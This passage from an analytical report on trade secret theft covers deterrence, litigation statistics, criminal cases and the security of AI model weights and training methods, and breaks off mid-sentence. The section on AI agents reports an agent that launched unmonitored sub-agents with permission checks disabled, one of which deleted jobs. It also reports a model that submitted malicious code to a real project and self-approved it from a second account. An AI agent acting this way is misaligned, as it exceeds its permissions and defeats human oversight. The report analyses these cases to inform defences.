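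Congress has nonetheless relied partly on harsher punishment. *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric* (Dreyfuss and Lobel, 2016) describes two amendments to the Economic Espionage Act, one of which increased the penalties. Nagin's evidence suggests that an owner would deter more theft by finding copied files within days, and making sure staff know it can, than harsher penalties would.

### Why more cases may not mean more theft

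US federal trade secret suits reached a record 1,552 in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026), a review by the consultancy CRA. AI-related filings rose 92% from their level in the first half of the year. The Daily Journal reported in *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026) that the number of suits in California's federal courts rose from 120 to 208.

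The official figures are much lower. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Intellectual Property Rights Cases Filed* lists 774 private suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act in the year to September 2025, and four by the government. Suits that rely only on state law explain part of the gap. But Lex Machina (2026), a legal data company, found claims under the federal Act in more than 80% of new suits, which would be over 1,200 suits. The official count probably misses many of these because it puts each suit in a single category.

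Criminal cases are far rarer than civil suits. Owners filed 486 civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act in its first year alone, while prosecutors brought about 124 cases under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*. The law firm Perkins Coie counted about 69 criminal trade secret cases during Barack Obama's eight years as president, or 8.6 a year, up from 7.2 before. Even a thief whose employer sued was therefore unlikely to face criminal charges.

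South Korean police reported 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Charges there have often not led to convictions. Of 33 cases under the country's main industrial technology law that reached a first verdict in 2021, 20 ended in acquittal and nine in a suspended sentence, according to the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby.

Taiwan has brought too few cases under its 2022 provisions to show a trend. The first, in August 2025, was against the TSMC engineers who had helped Tokyo Electron. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) reports a later case, from July 2026.

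If deterrence worked, one might expect the number of cases to fall. But that number depends on more than the number of thefts:

cases = thefts × share discovered × share of those taken to court

If thefts, the share discovered and the share taken to court each grew by about 6%, the number of cases would grow by about 20%. Cases could also grow by 20% while thefts fell by 20%, if owners discovered more of them or sued more readily. Better monitoring software raises the share discovered. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are suing because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their technology, which would raise the share taken to court. Dreyfuss and Lobel describe a similar expansion in criminal enforcement, with the FBI and other agencies putting more resources into investigations and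 into warning companies. Recent growth in civil suits also followed a dip in filings during the pandemic, according to LexisNexis' *Leading Practitioners Break Down Record Surge in Trade Secret Litigation*.

Some direct evidence suggests that lawsuits are a poor measure of theft. *Can You Keep a Secret?* examines what happened after US states banned non-compete agreements, which temporarily stop employees from joining a rival. More people changed jobs, which created more opportunities to take secrets with them, but in the long run owners filed fewer trade secret claims. The drop did not come from a decline in suits that combined trade secret and non-compete claims, or from companies relying less on secrecy. If anything, companies seemed to rely on it more.

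### What stronger trade secret laws changed

Economists have studied trade secret law by comparing US states that strengthened it at different times. The main studies measure research spending or patents, because companies report those, and none of them counts thefts.

Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, studied states that adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act between 1979 and 1998. He built an index of how strongly each state's law protected trade secrets and compared it with companies' research spending. After adoption, the average company spent 3.2% more on research in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% more in computers and office equipment. He found no significant change among makers of soap or industrial machinery.

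Companies may have invested more because they expected fewer thefts, because they expected the same number of thefts but better compensation, or because they were more willing to share secrets internally once the law was clearer. The study cannot separate these explanations.

The same law also seems to have led companies to patent less. A second study, Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), found 38.6% fewer patents one year after adoption, with smaller effects in later years. States might have adopted the law in response to something that was also changing patenting. To help isolate the law's effect, Png used states' adoption of three unrelated uniform laws, which reflects their general willingness to pass such laws. The drop is consistent with companies becoming more confident in secrecy, but that confidence could have been mistaken.

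Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, studied "inevitable disclosure", a legal doctrine that is especially hard on employees. It lets a court temporarily keep someone out of a new job that they could not do without using their old employer's secrets, even if they have taken nothing. In the leading case, from 1994, a court kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. California rejects the doctrine.

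The researchers followed about 354,000 inventors from 1976 to 2003. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in inventors' patents in states whose courts accepted the doctrine with changes elsewhere. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, as a rough measure of quality. Inventors' weighted output fell by 4–6% in the states that accepted the doctrine. When the researchers compared Illinois alone with seven other Midwestern states, the fall was about 7%. The effect was no longer statistically significant after five years, partly because fewer inventors remained in the comparison.

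Some of the fall came from companies choosing secrecy over patents, as in Png's study. But Contigiani and colleagues found a similar effect where companies were unlikely to have made that switch. They think inventors who could not easily change jobs had less reason to impress other employers. If they are right, a law that makes leaving harder might prevent some leaks but also reduce the number of inventions worth stealing.

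There is even less evidence on the effects of the national law. Levine and Seaman note that Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act despite little rigorous evidence about how such laws affect innovation. A UK government review likewise calls the empirical evidence on trade secrecy weak. A proper test of deterrence would need many companies' records of attempted thefts, collected the same way before and after a well-publicised punishment. Companies have these records in their security logs but have little reason to share them.

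### Thefts that followed well-known penalties

Comparing dates is a cruder test. A penalty can only deter people who act after it. The 2026 sentences in the TSMC case don't show whether prison deters, because the photography had ended the previous summer. The table lists cases where the copying came after a well-known event.

| Earlier event | Later copying | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Uber settle, February 2018 | Xiaolang Zhang takes Apple's car files, April 2018 | A large payment by an employer |
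| Zhang's arrest, July 2018 | Guangzhi Cao copies Tesla's code, late 2018; Jizhong Chen allegedly takes Apple's files, by January 2019 | An arrest in the same industry |
| Levandowski's sentence, August 2020, and pardon, January 2021 | Linwei Ding uploads Google's files, from May 2022 | A prison sentence that he never served |
| UMC's guilty plea, October 2020 | TSMC engineers let an outsider photograph their screens, from August 2023 | A $60 million fine for a company |
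| Ding's arrest, March 2024 | Xuechen Li allegedly copies xAI's files, summer 2025 | An arrest at an AI company |
| Ding's conviction, January 2026 | A worker allegedly takes OpenAI's device files, up to 2 June 2026 | A conviction, but not yet a sentence |

The second row gives the most reason to doubt that arrests deter theft. Chen joined Apple's car project at about the time the FBI arrested Zhang, who had worked on the same project. Chen must have heard about the arrest, but prosecutors say he copied confidential files within about six months. Cao left Tesla for XPeng, the company Zhang had been about to join.

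Ding worked for Google, the company Levandowski had stolen from, and Levandowski's case could have either deterred or reassured him. Google and prosecutors had pursued Levandowski for years, but a pardon had left him free. Because of the pardon, it is unclear whether Ding ignored the threat of prison or had concluded that it wouldn't be carried out.

All the copying in the table also came after a federal court sentenced the businessman Walter Liew to 15 years in prison in 2014 for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to Chinese companies. His sentence, among the longest for this kind of crime, did not stop any of the people in the table.

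The table includes only people whom penalties failed to deter, because those who were deterred did not copy anything. It shows that penalties do not stop everyone, but it cannot show how many people they do stop. If 20 engineers at Apple deleted old files from their home computers the week after Zhang's arrest, it would not appear in any court record. Penalties may also change how people steal. Someone who has read about Levandowski's 14,000 downloads might photograph a screen or copy notes by hand instead. Penalties could then seem to reduce theft when they had only made it harder to detect.

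### How lawsuits change what companies do

An established company is easier to deter than an engineer because it has money to lose, cannot flee, and has lawyers who follow court decisions closely. In US trade secret trials between 2023 and 2025, juries awarded over $1.2 billion, including $510 million in punitive damages, according to Lex Machina.

Managers at such a company rarely decide to steal, but they do decide how carefully to check new hires. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company has a 2% chance each year of losing $300 million because a new engineer brought stolen files. If screening costs $1 million a year and halves that chance, it reduces the expected annual loss by $3 million, so it is worthwhile even if no one at the company wanted the files.

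Several companies have behaved roughly as this predicts. Rivos's chief executive told new hires not to keep Apple's information. Nvidia dismissed the engineer who had stolen from Valeo, and it tried to remove his code, but only after the theft had come to light. Zoox paid Tesla and accepted an audit. Companies can also withdraw a job offer or keep a new engineer away from a competing product. Both reduce what the engineer gains from stealing, and an engineer who expects the new employer to reject the files has little reason to take them.

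Lex Machina estimates that about 65% of federal trade secret cases between 2023 and 2025 probably ended in a settlement, a lower share than in many other kinds of civil case. Settlements can get files back and impose audits long before a trial would. But the terms are often secret, so other companies cannot learn what the theft cost.

A lawsuit can also hurt an individual well before any verdict. Li, the former xAI engineer, faced an FBI investigation as well as xAI's suit. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, said that if he answered questions in the civil case, prosecutors could use his answers, and if he stayed silent, xAI could ask the court to hold that against him. This fits Nagin's point about arrests, because much of the harm comes from the accusation.

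The law gives companies some reason not to look too closely at what new hires may have taken. Uber's forensic check of Otto became evidence against Uber. A company that asks no questions may be harder to sue, as xAI found when it failed to tie OpenAI to what xAI's former staff had allegedly done. Ignoring obvious warning signs is still risky, because a court may decide that the company had reason to know of the theft.

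### Why the threat is often weak

Punishment usually comes late. US trade secret cases that reached trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days, just over three years. Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload, and Zhang almost six years after taking Apple's files.

The outcome is also hard to predict. CRA calls damages awards highly volatile and cites the software company Appian's case against its competitor Pegasystems. A Virginia jury awarded Appian more than $2 billion in 2022, and an appeals court threw the award out two years later.

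Criminal cases can fail even after many years. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped its case against related Chinese steel companies accused of stealing DuPont's pigment secrets. The case was 15 years old and a month-long trial had just begun, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Liew had served years in prison for selling the secrets, but the companies accused of receiving them were never convicted.

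Prosecutors have particular trouble proving economic espionage. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly three decades of cases that shows how hard it is to establish the crime's foreign element. Congress was considering changes to the Act's wording when Ding's judge threw out the seven espionage counts in August 2026. A broader offence would lead to more convictions, but it may not deter many more people, because ordinary trade secret theft already carries up to ten years in prison and the evidence that longer sentences deter crime is weak.

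People and companies that cannot pay damages are hard to deter with them. XTAL went bankrupt, so ASML could not collect its $845 million judgment. Levandowski could not pay the arbitration award against him either. A start-up with $20 million in assets loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $20 million or $845 million. Its founders may lose only the company, and XTAL's founder had another one in Beijing.

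A suspect who flees abroad has almost no chance of being punished. Weibao Wang left for China the evening law enforcement searched his home, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. After an indictment, someone like Wang still can't travel safely to the US or to countries that would hand him over. That may be a serious loss for a scientist with an international career, but a small one for someone who always planned to go home.

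### Export restrictions and sanctions

A government can also act against the company that benefits from a theft. The United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, cutting it off from the machines it needed, more than five years before the criminal case ended in acquittal.

The export restrictions were one of several measures against Jinhua. Its prosecution, together with UMC's, was the first case under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution* describes how the government used a tactic that was new at the time, filing a civil suit alongside the criminal charges to ask a court to block exports of memory chips that it said contained Micron's secrets. The export restrictions did the most damage, and they did not require a court's approval.

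In the formula, such measures reduce the gain from theft, because a thief's new employer may have every file it wants and still be unable to make or sell anything. The measures can affect people prosecutors cannot reach, if those people's employers depend on American equipment, customers or investors.

The October 2026 sanctions against Ding's start-up Zhisuan and its backers are milder. They were imposed under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and targets foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five sanctioned businesses or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). This probably matters little to Zhisuan, whose founder is under a US criminal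 sentence, but it matters more to MiraclePlus, the programme that had accepted Ding, because it runs investment funds and backs many other companies. Other investors now have a reason to ask founders where their technology came from.

These measures have two weaknesses. First, they can make secrets more worth stealing. A Chinese company that can't buy an American machine has more reason to steal its design, and an AI developer short of chips would gain more from a stolen method for using them efficiently. Second, a ban on sales to a whole industry gives companies no reward for staying honest, because it applies to each of them however it behaves. A restriction imposed in response to a theft may still deter the next company from stealing.

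Export restrictions also require much less proof than a conviction, so the government can impose them quickly, but it can also punish a company for something it did not do. Judge Chesney acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but the restrictions stayed in place. The case for restrictions is strongest where the evidence of theft is good and the company depends on goods it cannot get elsewhere.

### The cost of accusing the wrong people

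The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade secret theft and economic espionage. It soon expanded to academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. In 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 initiative cases. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

Some of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a jury could not agree on a verdict. By then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. Neither man was accused of stealing a trade secret. The department ended the initiative the next month, saying that it had created a harmful perception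 of bias. An internal review had not found that prosecutors acted out of prejudice.

An earlier mistaken prosecution is more relevant to technical secrets. In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending China the design of a pocket heater, a device for making superconducting films. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later, after other physicists explained that the drawings he had sent showed a different device. Investigators could easily make a similar mistake with AI training methods, because it may take an expert in that area to tell a secret technique from a published one.

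Mistakes like these harm the accused and also weaken deterrence, because staying honest offers less protection if innocent people face arrest too. Such mistakes may also drive researchers away. In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the US said they did not feel safe as researchers there. AI developers employ many researchers from China, and losing them to a competitor abroad would transfer more know-how than most of the thefts in the court records.

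A Justice Department official, quoted by The Washington Times (2020), said that China was involved in over 90% of economic espionage prosecutions since 2011 and, in some way, in more than two-thirds of trade secret theft cases. These figures depend partly on where investigators looked, and they don't show how likely a given Chinese employee is to steal. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 1,500 of them from China, and three of the 5,000 are thieves, including two from China. If the company watched only its staff from China, it would be watching 1,498 innocent people and would miss the third thief. Checking everyone who has just resigned would be fairer and would probably catch more thieves.

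## What would keep an insider from copying model weights?

Model weights are easier to guard than most of the secrets in the car and chip cases, but a developer that loses them has less chance of repairing the damage. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers or photograph them from a screen, and few people need to handle the file. But a thief who gets a copy can use it the same day, so developers have to rely mainly on preventing the copying.

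### Why the courts can do less

Most stolen designs needed a lot more work before anyone could profit from them. This gave the owners time to act and let judges intervene while the work was still under way. Uber was still developing its sensor when Judge Alsup took Levandowski off lidar work.

A thief could use stolen weights with almost no further work. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run such a model, a thief would need only its architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power, which Nevo and colleagues estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief could also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

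A court could order a company to stop using stolen weights, and this might work well against an established rival that sold access to the model openly. The order would do nothing about copies that had already spread online, as Meta's weights did, or about a criminal group or intelligence agency that kept its copy hidden. Damages would not help much if the thief were an employee, who probably could not pay what a leading model cost to train.

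A stolen model does not improve, and the developer's next release may overtake it within months, so a commercial rival might not gain from it for long. But a model that can help someone make a weapon or break into computers can still do so after better models appear.

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

The size of the file is the developer's main advantage. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte (10^12 bytes). Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so

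time to copy = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed

At 1 gigabit per second, copying the weights takes 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double both times. The table compares the weights with material from the car cases.

| Material | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
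|---|---|---|---|
| Valeo's source code | 6 gigabytes | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |
| The Google repository that Levandowski downloaded | 9.7 gigabytes | 78 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| The folder on Xiaolang Zhang's wife's laptop | 40 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 9 hours |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. At 10 megabits per second, sending out the weights would take more than a week, while Google's lidar designs would have taken an afternoon and a short document describing a training method would take about a second. Egress limits are therefore one of the few defences that work much better for weights than for any of the secrets in the earlier cases.

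Slowing the copying to nine days helps only if somebody notices it within that time. Apple caught Zhang that quickly, but xAI says it needed about three weeks to discover Xuechen Li's copying, and most of the other owners took months or years. To make copying a terabyte take three weeks, the developer would have to set the cap at about 4.4 megabits per second. It would also need an alarm for unusually high outgoing traffic and someone to respond to it.

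The developer can't set the cap as low as it likes, because a commercial model has to send its answers to customers. Language models write in word fragments called tokens, which take up roughly four bytes each, so a service that produces a million tokens a second has to send 4 megabytes a second. At that speed, a terabyte could leave in just under three days. A busier service would need a higher cap, so its developer would have less time to notice a theft. The developer can set a tighter cap on servers used only for research, because they don't send answers to customers.

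### Why insiders are in RAND's third class

The weight security levels (WSLs) come from the 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of stealing weights, including ordinary hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and scored how feasible each method was for each class. A defence against a method belongs in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use that method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later named the levels WSLs to distinguish them from the levels for training methods.

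| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| WSL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers, or capable groups that aren't trying very hard |
| WSL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hackers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| WSL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
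| WSL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The most capable states |

RAND puts disgruntled employees and crime syndicates in the same class, though they have little in common, because a robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment. The two sets of measures overlap only partly, so WSL3 includes both. A company at WSL2 may be well protected against ordinary hackers but still exposed to its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

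The third class fits an employee who acts alone or for a competitor. A state could also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. RAND lists all three among its 38 methods. WSL3 would probably not be enough against an insider with an intelligence agency's help.

The levels are based on expert judgement, not on tests of companies that reached them. Only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed much more about how feasible methods such as bribery were than about how feasible ordinary hacking was. The framework is a sensible checklist, but developers can't use it to estimate how likely a given insider is to succeed.

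### What each measure stops

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to let fewer people near the file. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

With 20 people it is about 2%. Apple could not have limited access to so few people, because its car engineers had to read the designs they were working on. AI researchers and customers need a model's answers, but hardly any of them need to read its weights. RAND therefore recommends that authorised staff use a restricted program that runs the model for them and makes the weights file hard to copy. Staff can still do most of their research this way, and a curious or angry employee has no direct access to the file.

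Storing weights only on servers keeps them off laptops and personal drives, where many of the files in the car cases ended up. It also prevents accidental losses, such as a laptop left on a train. This works only if the developer keeps track of every copy.

Requiring a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights stops an insider who acts alone, as most of the people in the car cases did. It also creates a witness. If both employees have to confirm with physical security keys, a borrowed password like the ones Chen Wei-chieh used at TSMC is not enough.

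The second person has to pay attention, though. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that staff who approve commands for its AI coding agents become less careful because almost all of the commands are harmless. Someone who approves two requests a month for access to the weights is more likely to ask questions than someone who approves fifty a day.

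Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. Encryption normally protects a file only in storage and in transit. The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator might then be able to read them in memory. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, and it has to prove which software it is running before it receives the key. This guards against people who control the machine but have no reason to see the model, such as a cloud company's technicians. Developers often run their models on other companies' machines. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Opus 4.6 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. RAND does not require confidential computing until WSL4, and then only "when available". Egress limits built into the hardware also belong to WSL4, so a developer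 that aimed only for the level meant for insiders could miss two measures that would help against insiders.

An insider-threat programme makes someone responsible for putting separate warnings together, which can stop a theft that nobody would recognise from a single clue. At Google, nobody connected the evidence against Linwei Ding until an outsider provided a tip. A good programme combines security logs with reports from managers and colleagues, and gives staff an easy way to raise a concern.

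Decoy files reduce false alarms. A developer can place a file that looks like model weights where nobody has any reason to open it, so opening it almost certainly warrants investigation. Decoys catch people who search for weights, but they are less useful against someone who already works with the real ones.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at WSL3, so that one mistake does not expose the weights. If each layer misses one attempt in ten and the layers fail independently, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. Real layers are rarely fully independent, so the actual figure would be higher.

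Testing by an external team can show whether the measures work together. At WSL3, RAND recommends an elite team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team should play the part of an insider as well as a hacker, because many security tests start from outside the company and would miss the weaknesses that matter here. If the team gets the weights, the developer has found a gap before a thief did. The developer learns less from a failed attempt, because a real insider might have years to prepare and the testers perhaps a few weeks.

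### What Anthropic promises and discloses

Anthropic's published security plans show how one leading developer's promises about insiders have changed since 2024. In October of that year, Anthropic described the measures it intended to adopt under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included most of the measures above. Staff would get temporary access to weights only after giving a reason and getting approval, researchers would have tools that did not expose the weights directly, and outside testers would simulate insider threats. Anthropic called the plans non-binding.

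Anthropic began applying its AI Safety Level 3 standard in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That same month, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable insiders under a state's control or influence. The revised standard excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved.

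The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The standard was meant mainly to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk.

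The argument is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by publishing the weights. Anthropic could reply that this is unlikely, and so far no insider at a leading developer is known to have done it. But that reply depends on how trustworthy a particular group of people is, and the reasoning hardly applies to theft by a rival or a government that wants the model for itself.

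The word "sophisticated" is also misleading, because it refers to access rather than skill. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees who would find it easiest to take the weights.

By then Anthropic was also justifying the exclusion differently, saying that defending against such people, and against the most capable states, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had said that the risk did not warrant the protection. Both reasons can be true, but the later one is much less reassuring.

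The standard does not cover these insiders, but they still face controls. The February report lists ten, and some would restrict even an employee with valid credentials: egress limits, approval by a second employee, a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's secure systems, and central monitoring. Several others, such as hardware security keys, approved devices and hourly logins, mainly stop an outsider who has stolen someone's credentials. Anthropic does not claim that the ten together would stop a determined insider.

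Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI systems that could automate AI research, it recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level, with enough compartmentalisation, control and monitoring that even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because less careful developers might overtake one that slowed down to meet the standard. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It is also funding experimental security research.

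A month later Anthropic published another risk report, summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. The report still excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against them and the most capable states. It again listed ten controls but withheld its caveats about six of them. Developers have good reasons not to publish the weaknesses in their security, but outsiders cannot tell from such a list how well that security works. Anthropic also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow. It is making its models harder to misuse and their answers harder to use for training rival models, and people who can no longer do either have more reason to want the weights.

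Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some concrete progress in a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These are the right measures against insider theft, but Anthropic did not say how many people still had access, which would be the most useful number to know.

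### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so it must cover insiders.

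The law does not set a minimum level of security. A developer that said its defences could not stop some insiders would probably comply, provided it described the measures it did take and followed them. The main legal risk is in promising more than it delivers, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. This might encourage cautious promises like Anthropic's. The developer may redact the published framework to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

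The duty to report incidents covers few thefts. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an employee sold a model to a foreign company and nobody got hurt, this provision would not require the developer to report the theft. Thefts of weights could therefore happen without appearing in the public record.

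According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The protection for employees who report problems may do more for security than the fines. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers that it has broken the law, which includes failing to follow its own framework. If the framework promised strict limits on access to the weights, an engineer who knew that hundreds of people could open them could safely report it. Contractors do not have this protection because the amendments removed them from coverage.

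### Contractors, evaluators and AI agents

A developer has to guard against contractors as well as employees. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of the tip, but they had been able to use that model for about two weeks.

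The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights, which shows why it helps to keep the two kinds of access separate. Anthropic could end the misuse by cancelling the key, but that would not have stopped anyone from using a copied file. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's models for such vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them.

Independent evaluators' access is harder to limit because their job is to look for weak points. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. An evaluator who has done such work knows more about the gaps in a company's defences than most employees do. Keeping evaluators out would remove this risk but leave the developer as the only judge of its own security.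 Evaluators can do most of their work without their own copy of the model, so a developer can give them deep access to people, documents and models while withholding the weights.

AI agents are a less familiar kind of insider. Developers use them to write code, run experiments and manage computing clusters, with permissions much like those of the staff they work for. Anthropic explicitly counts AI systems as insiders in its policy, and says it must now guard both against people stealing its models and against the models breaking out of its systems.

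No AI agent is known to have stolen its developer's weights, but agents have acted in ways that security staff would take very seriously in an employee. At Anthropic, an agent working on a cluster with very sensitive resources started other agents with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted many jobs. Monitoring did not cover any of them, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

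In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and switching off their usual safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and approved the change from a second account it controlled. A rule that requires two people to approve a request doesn't work if one agent controls both accounts. A developer whose agents can request access to weights needs to make sure that an agent cannot also approve the request, for example by requiring a person to touch a physical key.

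An AI agent has no career, savings or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit or prison that might hold back an engineer cannot deter it. If a person told the agent to take the weights, prosecutors could charge that person. If nobody did, there might be no one to charge, because the crime requires intent. The developer could still be liable for harm the agent caused to others, which gives it a reason to control the agent.

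Agents also never resign, so a developer cannot rely on the check that resignation triggers, which caught human thieves fastest. In other ways, agents are easier to control than people. A developer can give an agent only the permissions a task needs and withdraw them when the task ends. It can record everything the agent does without invading anyone's privacy, and it can stage the same opportunity for theft a thousand times and count how often the agent takes it. Since developing an earlier version of Mythos, Anthropic has had its models search for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them.

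Developers do not yet make full use of these advantages. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's monitors in August checked only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the summer's hacking incidents occurred. By the end of the month, the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

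## What would keep training methods from leaving with staff, and at what cost?

Training methods resemble the secrets in the car and chip cases far more than model weights do, because an employee can leave with them in a notebook or in memory. The experiment logs of any AI company are a close equivalent of Levandowski's 61-page list of his team's goals and solved problems.

A lawsuit is unlikely to help in time. Many methods leave no visible trace in the finished model, a competitor can try one out in days, and xAI's claims against OpenAI did not survive a motion to dismiss. A developer therefore has to limit what each employee learns, or influence when employees leave and where they go.

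### What a method is worth, and for how long

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. The older estimate of a halving every eight months amounts to roughly a threefold improvement each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold improvement. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests, and assumed that

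capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra computing power buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family shared a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

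e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Two of the Llama families imply a four- or fivefold improvement. The third implies a twentyfold improvement, but Ho and colleagues trust that estimate less.

Anthropic's leaders also give methods much of the credit. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that more efficient training lets models improve with the same computing power or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

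These rates give a rough idea of how far ahead a single method puts its owner. If a method cuts the computing power needed by a factor of *s*, and the whole field improves by a factor of *r* each year, then

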